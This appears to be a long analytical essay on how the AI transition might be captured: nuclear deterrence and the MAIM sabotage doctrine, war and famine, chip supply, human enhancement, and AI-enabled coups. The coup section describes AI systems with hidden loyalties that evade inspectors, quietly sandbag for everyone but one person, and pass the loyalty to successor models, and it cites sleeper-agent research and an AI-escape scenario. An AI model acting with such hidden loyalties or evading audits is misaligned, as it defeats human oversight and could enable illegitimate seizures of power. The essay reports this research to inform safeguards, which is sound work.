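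Destroying a rival's nuclear arsenal means finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at the same moment. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The rival can also add decoys or move its submarines into large lakes. Fearon thinks defence is even harder, because a country that can't get its missiles through could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities. He points out that North Korea's economy is minuscule beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two researchers, even a strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would leave enough to do unacceptable damage. China has roughly 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive such a strike.

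If Fearon is right, Leader would still lose 70 points by fighting a war next year, so the war would be worth only 95 − 70 = 25 points to it. Leader would do better to keep its promise, which would leave it with 60 points, so Rival would have much less reason to attack.

His argument is strong if the lead is only a few months, because new weapons need factories and training as well as designs. It is weaker if takeoff is very fast, because Rival might have no time to add decoys or move submarines. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that such a takeoff could "really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a country might also attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period may be the one before AGI, because nobody will be sure what anyone else has.

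### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, and that governments could use the threat of intervention as a deterrent. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

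Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each country would watch the others' AI projects. If one seemed to be making a bid for dominance, its rivals would warn it, then turn to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would make the bid. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is credible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and because AI companies guard their secrets poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until governments had agreed on ways to check each other's projects.

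Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to see what the other does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model trained cheaply. A spy agency could miss the decisive advance. If a country stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the agency could also mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence and trigger an attack on it.

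Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections. They add that in most projections, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to react. The first point is fair, but even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

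Setting a threshold for an attack is harder. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous level of AI and interrupt progress there. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning the point at which AIs design their successors without human researchers. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

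The comparison with cyberattacks is weak because an attack that blacks out a country happens suddenly, whereas AI companies already automate part of their research and automate more each month. Rivals could reasonably disagree about whether a company with three human supervisors and a hundred thousand AI researchers had crossed the line into full automation.

Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies learn to resist hackers and saboteurs, rivals will have only missiles left to threaten them with. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on escalation steps in advance and to avoid protecting projects so heavily that rivals panic. Limiting protection conflicts with ordinary security, because much of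 what stops a thief also stops a saboteur. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run in November 2026 partly to protect its models from thieves.

The threat may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a country loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project against attack would take money and time, and that pressing on regardless would reveal a country's intentions. They also concede that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of stopping or copying the leader.

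Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts rough odds on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. By the same estimates, there is a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they leave a sizeable chance of war even though the argument is meant to support stability.

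Governments have begun to treat data centres as targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and cut off banking and payment services. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Iranian media said that Iran had also targeted a third centre, in Bahrain, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. Attacking a nuclear power's best AI laboratory in peacetime would be a far bigger step than striking a company's data centres during a conflict.

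Some Americans want their government to prepare for that step. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report by Jacob Stokes, who advised the Obama administration on national security. Stokes urges planning for strikes on Chinese data centres if China is about to reach AGI. But he calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Others want to make a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the invented example, this would raise the 10 points that Rival expects to keep, making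 an attack less tempting.

### A war that destroys the transition

A large nuclear war would be the most likely to end the transition, and most of its victims would die of hunger. Soot from burning cities dims sunlight for years if it reaches the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out.

In *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather to simulate fish catches and harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped.

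| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

A war between the United States and China might fall between the last two rows, since China has far fewer warheads than Russia. It would be worse if Russia joined.

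The main dispute is about the soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated the fire from one small bomb over a district modelled on suburban Atlanta. Little of the soot rose high enough to last, and they concluded that a hundred such bombs would not cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and two colleagues replied that the district contained much less fuel than a dense Asian city, and that the simulation stopped after forty minutes, while real fires would burn for hours. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage, from how much would burn to how high the smoke would rise.

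Newer work on food supports both sides. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated maize growth at more than 38,000 places and found that the largest war would cut the world's maize harvest by about 80%, though hardier varieties would reduce the loss slightly. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) argued that the world could in principle feed everyone even then, if countries kept trading, rationed food, stopped feeding crops to animals, and turned to seaweed and crops that tolerate cold. Xia's figures include only limited adaptation, so they are probably too high if countries cooperate, but countries that have just fought a nuclear war may not. A death toll in the billions is therefore credible for the largest war, but far from certain.

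Even in the worst row, about 2.5 billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1950. Cotton-Barratt guesses, without modelling it, that a nuclear war would come nowhere near killing everyone and would not undo most technological progress. The chip industry is more fragile than humanity because its main centres are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and several of these would probably be targets. Survivors in Australia or Argentina might have the textbooks and an intact government but no advanced chip factories. This seems likely to delay the transition by decades. The transition would be missed only if recovery also failed, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time.

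### A war that delays the transition

A war over Taiwan could delay AI even if no one used nuclear weapons. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at one company, TSMC. Bombing, a blockade or sabotage could stop production within days.

Replacing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be slow. The company started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there at the end of 2024, with help from experienced engineers and suppliers in Taiwan. In April 2025 its chairman, C. C. Wei, said that Arizona would have about 30% of the company's most advanced capacity once all the planned factories there were finished. The chips also need packaging, which joins processors to memory. When the Arizona factory produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for this step. At the time,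 Amkor, a packaging company, planned to start production in Arizona in early 2028.

These dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the stock of AI chips would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, adding 1.5 times the starting stock in the first year. Suppose also that, without Taiwan, other factories add a fifth of that first-year amount each year until replacement factories open. If replacement takes four years, the stock grows to 2.2 times its starting size, which it would normally have reached in ten months, so the delay is about three years. The delay is about a year and a half if replacement takes two years, and nearly five years if it takes six.

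The delay to AI itself would probably be shorter, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the chips they had. It could be much longer if the war also stopped ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced chips. A reasonable estimate is that losing Taiwan alone would delay AI by one to five years, which is far too short to count as a missed transition.

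The loss would also hurt the United States more than China. American companies depend on Taiwan for most of their AI chips, while American export controls have already forced China to rely more on its own. If the Chinese government feared an American lead in AI, it would therefore have another reason to attack Taiwan, since it could slow the United States without striking American soil.

### A war that somebody wins

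The winner of a war can capture the transition only if it can still build and run advanced AI afterwards. A trained model is the easiest part to protect, because it is a file that a government can copy to many bunkers. Data centres are much harder to protect, since they need a working power grid and constant cooling. Delaney warns that a few nuclear explosions high above a country could damage its grid and electronics badly enough to set AI back by years. The winner also needs a government that still controls its territory and a supply of new chips to replace those that fail.

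Conquering Taiwan would not provide the chips, though the conqueror would probably get TSMC's buildings and some of its engineers. The factories depend on foreign parts, chemicals and software updates, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most important machines.

A winner is therefore most likely to emerge from a short war without nuclear weapons, or from a campaign of sabotage that cripples one side's AI but not the other's. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, that winner still couldn't safely invade a loser that had kept its nuclear missiles. It would have to turn its lead into economic dominance, or wait until it could disarm the loser. After a larger war, the country best placed to continue developing advanced AI might be one that had stayed out of the fighting.

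Cotton-Barratt doubts that a nuclear war would save humanity from dangerous AI by stopping the race. The surviving powers would be more frightened and hostile than before, so they would have stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for developing it carefully.

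## An enhanced minority of humans

An older worry is that some people could capture the Singularity, without a war or a winning country, by improving their bodies and minds when the rest can't. Two of the routes to the Singularity that Vinge listed in 1993 were improving the human brain biologically and linking brains closely to computers. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote about the "genetic design" of humans as early as 1966, according to the history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. The worry reached a wide public in 1997 with the film *Gattaca*, set in a world where parents shape their children's genes. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (Ogbunugafor and Edge, 2022) calls the film a canonical reference in debates about the subject.

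### Lee Silver's GenRich and Naturals

The same year, the Princeton geneticist Lee Silver published a more detailed scenario in his book *Remaking Eden*. He retold it for a newspaper in *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998). In the United States of 2350, a tenth of the population carry synthetic genes designed in laboratories. These people, the GenRich, control the economy and the media. The rest, called Naturals, work as labourers or in low-paid services.

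The division grows slowly. Twenty-first-century parents pay clinics to select embryos and later to add genes. Their children inherit the additions and buy more for their own children, so enhancements accumulate. For two centuries some Natural families save enough to join the GenRich, but then the gap becomes too wide. Natural children attend poor state schools, the two groups rarely meet, and GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals. By 2350 about 90% of the few mixed couples are infertile, and biologists in the story expect two separate species by the year 3000.

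Nobody seizes power in this scenario. Silver thought Aldous Huxley was wrong, in *Brave New World*, to expect governments to take over reproduction, because parents are the ones who want successful children. He also expected bans to fail, because a clinic can run as a small business in whichever country allows it, while a nuclear weapon costs billions and needs materials that governments control.

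The split into two species is the weakest part of the scenario. Silver points out that people bred wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations, but those breeds can still interbreed, and 2350 is only about twelve human generations away. Artificial chromosomes could make mixed couples infertile, since chromosomes have to pair up when the body makes eggs and sperm. But a clinic able to add a chromosome could probably help such a couple have children.

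The GenRich would also have to be very strict about marrying only each other. Suppose one GenRich person in ten marries a Natural in each generation, and the children count as GenRich. The average inherited advantage then shrinks by about 9% a generation, and only a third of it is left after twelve generations, unless new enhancements replace what is lost.

A ruling class doesn't need to be a separate species, and it may not even need to be superior. In *All in the Genes* (Darnovsky and Greely, 2008), the campaigner Marcy Darnovsky argued that expensive procedures that produce "(or claim to produce)" better children would probably worsen inequality and lead to new discrimination. An employer who believes an enhancement works may hire the enhanced applicant even if it doesn't.

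### Robin Hanson's copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson imagined a much faster division in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that researchers learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells, before they understand how the whole brain thinks. They could then scan a person's brain, record every part and connection, and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson called such a mind an upload, and later an "em", short for emulation. If the model is good enough, it behaves like the original person and can do the same work.

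An upload could run much faster than a brain. Hanson calculated that one with a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as we do. But he thought copying would matter more, because a copy of a trained adult can start work at once.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy's life would be worth living. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardware for one copy costs $10,000 a year and the lawyer is content with another $5,000. The lawyer will be copied until contract lawyers earn $15,000, even if they earned $150,000 before. Most human lawyers lose their jobs, and many of the remaining lawyers are copies of the same person. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

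The uploads in this scenario own themselves, but most begin life in debt to investors, who lend them money for hardware and collect a large part of their wages. Hanson warned against treating uploads as property, partly because slaves revolt. He also feared that thieves would copy uploads and torture the copies into working.

Ordinary people's wages fall too, although total wealth rises. How they fare depends on what they own. In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, the economy may double every few weeks. If it doubled every month, $1,000 that kept pace with it would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings would gain nothing from this growth and would also have no job. Hanson advised people to diversify their assets early, and expected those who did not become uploads to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". For those who lost out, he suggested a tax on uploads, but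 admitted that it would take money from poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans.

Critics doubted both the reasoning and the premise. A review at Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still found that the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson gave the whole forecast less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving accurate, according to Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

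The premise that emulation would come before human-level AI now looks wrong. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that veteran AI researchers typically estimated that the previous twenty years of progress had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster, while emulation has barely begun. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take a working model as well as a wiring map.

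Much of Hanson's economics also applies to AI, since AI runs fast and is cheap to copy. The main difference is that a company owns its AI model outright, so it doesn't need to lend the model anything or pay it a wage.

### Whether a few could leave quietly

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of the Singularity. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion ran for two weeks on a mailing list, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

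The mailing-list post *Singularity* quotes a comment by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who thought that "most of humanity won't take part". He argued that something always slows a runaway process, such as breakdowns or a lack of power. If a small group did get far ahead, the rest would barely notice, but the group would still need physical necessities and protection from an envious majority. Vinge replied that the group would soon have its own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind.

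Benford's two claims are hard to reconcile. If the few depend on everyone else for food and power, the many have something to bargain with and will certainly notice. If Vinge is right that the few can supply themselves, they might still want the same land and electricity as other people. They could plausibly leave unnoticed only if they wanted things that nobody else uses. Vinge mentioned one example, the surface of a neutron star, where a superintelligence might prefer to live because it could process data faster.

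Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, asked the more useful question of whether inventions appear faster than they spread. He thought a genetic upper class highly unlikely because the technology would have to take much longer than a human generation to spread. Mobile phones were toys for rich Swedes in the 1980s, but a decade later a large share of the population had one. Vinge agreed that geography would matter less, but suggested that the divide might reappear inside rich countries, perhaps "city block by city block".

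### Ray Kurzweil's falling prices

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted a Singularity, makes the same argument about phones. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), Joseph Ting, an Australian academic, asked whether enhanced people might outlive and exploit those who couldn't afford enhancement. Kurzweil answered that the price of information technology falls by about 50% a year. He said that only the rich can afford a technology at first, when it doesn't work well, and that "by the time a technology is perfected it is almost free". He told PBS that the wealthy would have more exclusive information but that the minimum available to everybody would rise.

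Ting was only partly persuaded. He answered that a cheap phone in sub-Saharan Africa is still much worse than the latest iPhone, and that a similar gap in quality would persist between enhancements.

Both can be right. Suppose the price of an enhancement halves every year, and a rich family can pay a hundred times as much as an average one. The average family can then buy it about six and a half years later, which is Kurzweil's point. But by then the rich are buying something six and a half years newer, so the lag never closes. In ordinary times such a lag is too short to create a hereditary class, but if a century of progress happened in a decade, the same lag would be like living 65 years behind.

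The larger problem is that medicine is only partly information technology. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 now, and in some years the price fell even faster than Kurzweil's rule predicts. But in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which any embryo selection requires, produced its first baby in 1978, and one cycle in the United States still costs roughly $15,000 to $20,000. Much of that pays for doctors, laboratories and drugs. IVF has spread furthest where governments pay for it, as in Israel. Public funding for embryo selection may therefore help poorer families more than waiting for the price to fall.

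### What people can buy in 2026

Silver's first step, embryo selection, is now on sale. A clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo. A company then reads the DNA and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score for each trait or disease. The American company Nucleus Genomics says it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

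Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, parents who choose the best embryo would gain only about half of it, or seven points, because without the test they would get an average embryo rather than the worst. Seven points would move an average child to about the 68th percentile. The typical gain would be smaller, because many patients have far fewer than ten usable embryos and many transfers fail.

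Nobody has measured such a gain in children. The first child known to have come from polygenic selection was born in 2020. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points using the weaker scores available in 2019. They also tested height scores on 28 large families whose children had grown up, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them.

The health benefits are easier to defend but often small. Schizophrenia affects about one person in a hundred, so halving the risk would spare one child in two hundred. Metacelsus, who is using embryo selection himself, points out in *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (2026) that a boy born in 2027 with a high risk of heart disease probably won't fall ill until middle age, when treatment may be much better. Porneso reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that professional organisations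 call the companies' promises premature and reckless. Ilic argues in *Embryo testing* (2026) that the tests now produce more information than doctors can use.

Prices for embryo testing vary widely. In 2025 Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo and Nucleus about $6,000 for a set. The podcast episode *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026) takes its title from the price at Herasight, a rival. Parents also pay for IVF, which accounts for only about one American birth in forty. No public register counts how many of those parents chose an embryo by polygenic score. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that the companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. That pressure could spread well before the tests improve much.

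Brain implants are further from creating an elite. More than a million people have cochlear implants, which cost tens of thousands of dollars with surgery, but these only restore some hearing to deaf people. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 people in its trials in January 2026. They had paralysis or similar conditions and did not buy the implant, which had no market price. In a separate trial, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in a man who could no longer speak clearly. A computer turned his attempted speech into text with 97.5% accuracy, at about 32 words a minute. This was an enormous gain for him, but a healthy person, who speaks at about 160 words a minute in ordinary conversation, would have no use for it.

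### Whether AI will get there first

AI will very probably overtake biological enhancement before enhancement can divide humanity. Embryo selection is slow because children have to grow up. A 35-point lead in IQ would take five generations, or about 150 years, even if each generation gained a full seven points and had children only with other enhanced people. A child selected today will not start work until the late 2040s. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The conclusion would hold even if it arrived almost twenty years later.

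AI might also speed up enhancement by working out which genes to change or by designing better implants. But the AI would first have to be very good at research, and by then enhanced scientists would no longer have much of an advantage. An implant that connects its wearer to a powerful AI would also give limited advantage, because most of the ability would come from the AI, which other people could use through a phone.

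Silver's scenario becomes more plausible if governments halt AI for a century or more but leave genetics alone, because small advantages would then have time to accumulate. Enhancement could also divide people after AI has transformed medicine, if treatments that double the human lifespan or greatly raise intelligence go only to a few. The people who controlled the AI could refuse to share the treatments even if they were cheap to produce.

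## A coup by the people who control the leading AI

Control over the leading AI could also give a few people control over a government. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to help.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's special forces would not storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was organising the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, while most of the regular army stood aside. Kapp gave up in less than a week, after civil servants ignored his orders, central bank officials refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water and electricity.

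This dependence on other people may also explain why states and economies have served people's interests. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they did so only because they needed people to take part. They fear that people will lose influence little by little as machines replace them, without anybody seizing power. A coup would cause the same loss suddenly. If machines had done the work of Kapp's civil servants and obeyed Kapp, nobody could have refused him.

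### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

The most detailed study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It is a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper considers AI well beyond today's, able to outdo the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

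Military robots could become loyal to a leader without anyone intending it. A head of state is often also commander-in-chief, so it sounds reasonable to ask that the robots obey the head of state. But if developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, they might carry out a president's order to close parliament under emergency powers, even while judges disagree about whether the order is legal. Designers of today's military AI avoid this problem by making it follow instructions and leaving legal judgments to a human operator. Without an operator, somebody has to decide in advance when a machine should disobey, and generals may not want weapons that can disobey.

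An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its owner while secretly working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that made it. This would be hard to arrange today because it takes a lot of technical work and many engineers could notice. But if obedient AI had replaced the engineers, a chief executive could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, until one generation designed systems for the army. Inspectors who tested only the finished weapons would not examine the earlier models where the secret loyalty began. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although Forethought considers present-day deception of this kind basic and easy to discover.

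Exclusive access means that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink, because training costs keep rising, because the first project to automate its research may get far ahead of the others, and because governments may merge projects for security. Fewer people inside each project could have access too. Employees use the strongest models today partly because they need them to build the next ones. Once AI does that work, a company can cite security to deny employees access, while its chief executive still demands full access.

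The risk factors reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the most capable AI can insert hidden loyalties that inspectors with weaker AI can't find. A secretly loyal model could also do poor work for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities without anybody noticing.

Elected leaders sometimes remove the limits on their power one at a time, which political scientists call backsliding, and AI could help them do this without an automated army. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI officials, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving supporters alone. The president could also use AI to replace civil servants, including those who run elections, who might refuse an order or leak it to the press. Forethought adds that a government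 funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do.

### From a research project to permanent rule

Forethought's study includes a fictional scenario that combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the United States merges its advanced AI research into a single national programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, broad authority. The project soon develops AI that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him.

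Reeves then worries that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. The armed forces test the new systems rigorously and find nothing, because the project's AI is far ahead of anything the testers have. Before long, Reeves secretly controls the army's drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state, promising a "more rational governance structure".

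The story ends there, but the study also describes what might follow. Reeves could replace even his closest allies with machines, which could go on pursuing his aims far into the future. He might then seek power abroad. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to seize the country that leads in AI and continue from there, perhaps by outgrowing every other economy. Similarly, *AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar) suggests that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government if AI then improves fast enough.

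Permanent rule over one country is more plausible than permanent rule over the world. If Fearon is right about how hard it is to disarm a nuclear power, Reeves could not safely attack some foreign governments. The scenario also requires every check to fail, with no rival project, no researcher who raises the alarm before losing their job, and an army that relies on AI from a single source.

The scenario's early steps are the most convincing because they don't require anyone to be planning a coup. Officials merge the research for security reasons, and Reeves replaces his staff with machines because they work faster. By the time he considers taking control of the army, he already has the means to do it.

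A small group could end up with this kind of power even if everyone involved means well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, AI escapes human control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, researchers regain control in time, and a small committee of officials and executives directs the superintelligence. The second ending is much happier, but it depends on a handful of people choosing not to take over the world. Later that year the project published a story by Alex Kastner, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, in which the CEO does so using hidden loyalties.

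### How likely such a capture is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave those assumptions an 80% and a 60% chance would put the chance that both hold and such a capture follows at 0.8 × 0.6 × 23%, or about 11%.

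More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leaders add up to about 8%.

Heads of government start with most of what a coup needs. They command the army and the police, they can order both to automate, and their demands for loyal AI look lawful. An autocrat has also already overcome most opposition at home. The chief executive of an AI company may have better AI, but the government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. If the two allied, the head of government would get the company's AI, and the government would no longer stand in the company's way.

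These percentages are mostly judgment. nonplus says the ranges are wide and the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a forecast into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it does not make the guesses more accurate. If a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole route has about a 6% chance. If each step has a 60% chance, the total is about 13%, and few people can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance for an event that has never happened.

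Other forecasters' estimates also vary widely. When Kastner's story appeared, members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at anywhere from 2% to 20%, assuming AI didn't take over. The ranking in nonplus's post is more useful than the percentages because it rests on an argument that readers can check. Because of the cut-off of 25 people, the 23% also excludes capture by a larger group, such as a ruling party with ten thousand privileged members.

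### Whether rivals or governments would stop it

Power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. Anyone attempting a takeover would start with far fewer resources than everyone else combined.

Rival AI companies are one obstacle to a coup. If three companies have equally good AI, two of them can help expose or resist a coup by the third. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) agrees that the leading companies have stayed within a few months of each other, but doubts that this will protect anyone once AI does the research. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. At twice the old speed, METR's estimate for Anthropic in October, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old speed. At twenty times the old speed, it equals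 five years. Six months of progress would not let a company defy an army, so Cotra's doubt is justified only if research accelerates much further.

Sam Altman takes the possibility seriously. In one of the endings he described, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames* (2026), a single company is powerful enough to shut out its competitors and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run their AI.

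Another objection is that AI spreads quickly through theft, imitation and independent discovery, but companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous abilities. A copied model's usefulness also depends on the chips available to run it, so a thief with a thousand chips can't match a company with a million. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A stolen copy of a model with a hidden loyalty will also have that loyalty.

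However, concentrated computing power is an obstacle for some plotters. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger companies, so their leaders would need those companies to cooperate or fail to notice the plot.

Governments are the strongest obstacle to a chief executive acting alone, since they can arrest people and cut off a data centre's electricity. Cotra worries that a company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Such AI might design weapons in only weeks, but building the factories to produce them would take much longer, so a government that was paying attention would probably have time to act. It is less certain that the government would understand what it saw. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her big worry is that society may lose its ability to understand events, either because technology changes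 too fast or because powerful people deliberately create confusion.

A government can't be relied on to stop a coup by its own leader. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch would then greatly influence what their AI is trained to do. Resistance would have to come from courts, legislators, civil servants and soldiers, and their ability to resist would depend on how many of them AI has replaced.

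Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, so even a partly automated army is dangerous. But Kapp took Berlin with his troops and still lost because he couldn't make the country function. Until machines can also run the ministries, banks and power stations, a coup by a robot army could fail for the same reason. The danger of permanent rule peaks later than the danger of a brief seizure of power, which gives governments some time to prepare.

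### Proposed safeguards

Forethought mainly proposes that developers train their AI models to obey the law and to refuse requests to weaken security or insert hidden loyalties. The models would then provide some of the resistance that human staff provide now. Forethought also proposes that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several senior officers, and a judge might have a veto. Armies would use AI from several independent companies, so that hidden loyalties in one company's models could not give anyone control of all the AI an army uses.

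Rules like these don't work if the people at the top can switch them off. Forethought therefore recommends that outside auditors check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and that security systems restrict senior executives as well as junior staff. It also recommends giving legislators and oversight bodies access to strong AI, so that they can keep up with the people they supervise. It advises against a single national project like Prometheus unless other dangers make one necessary.

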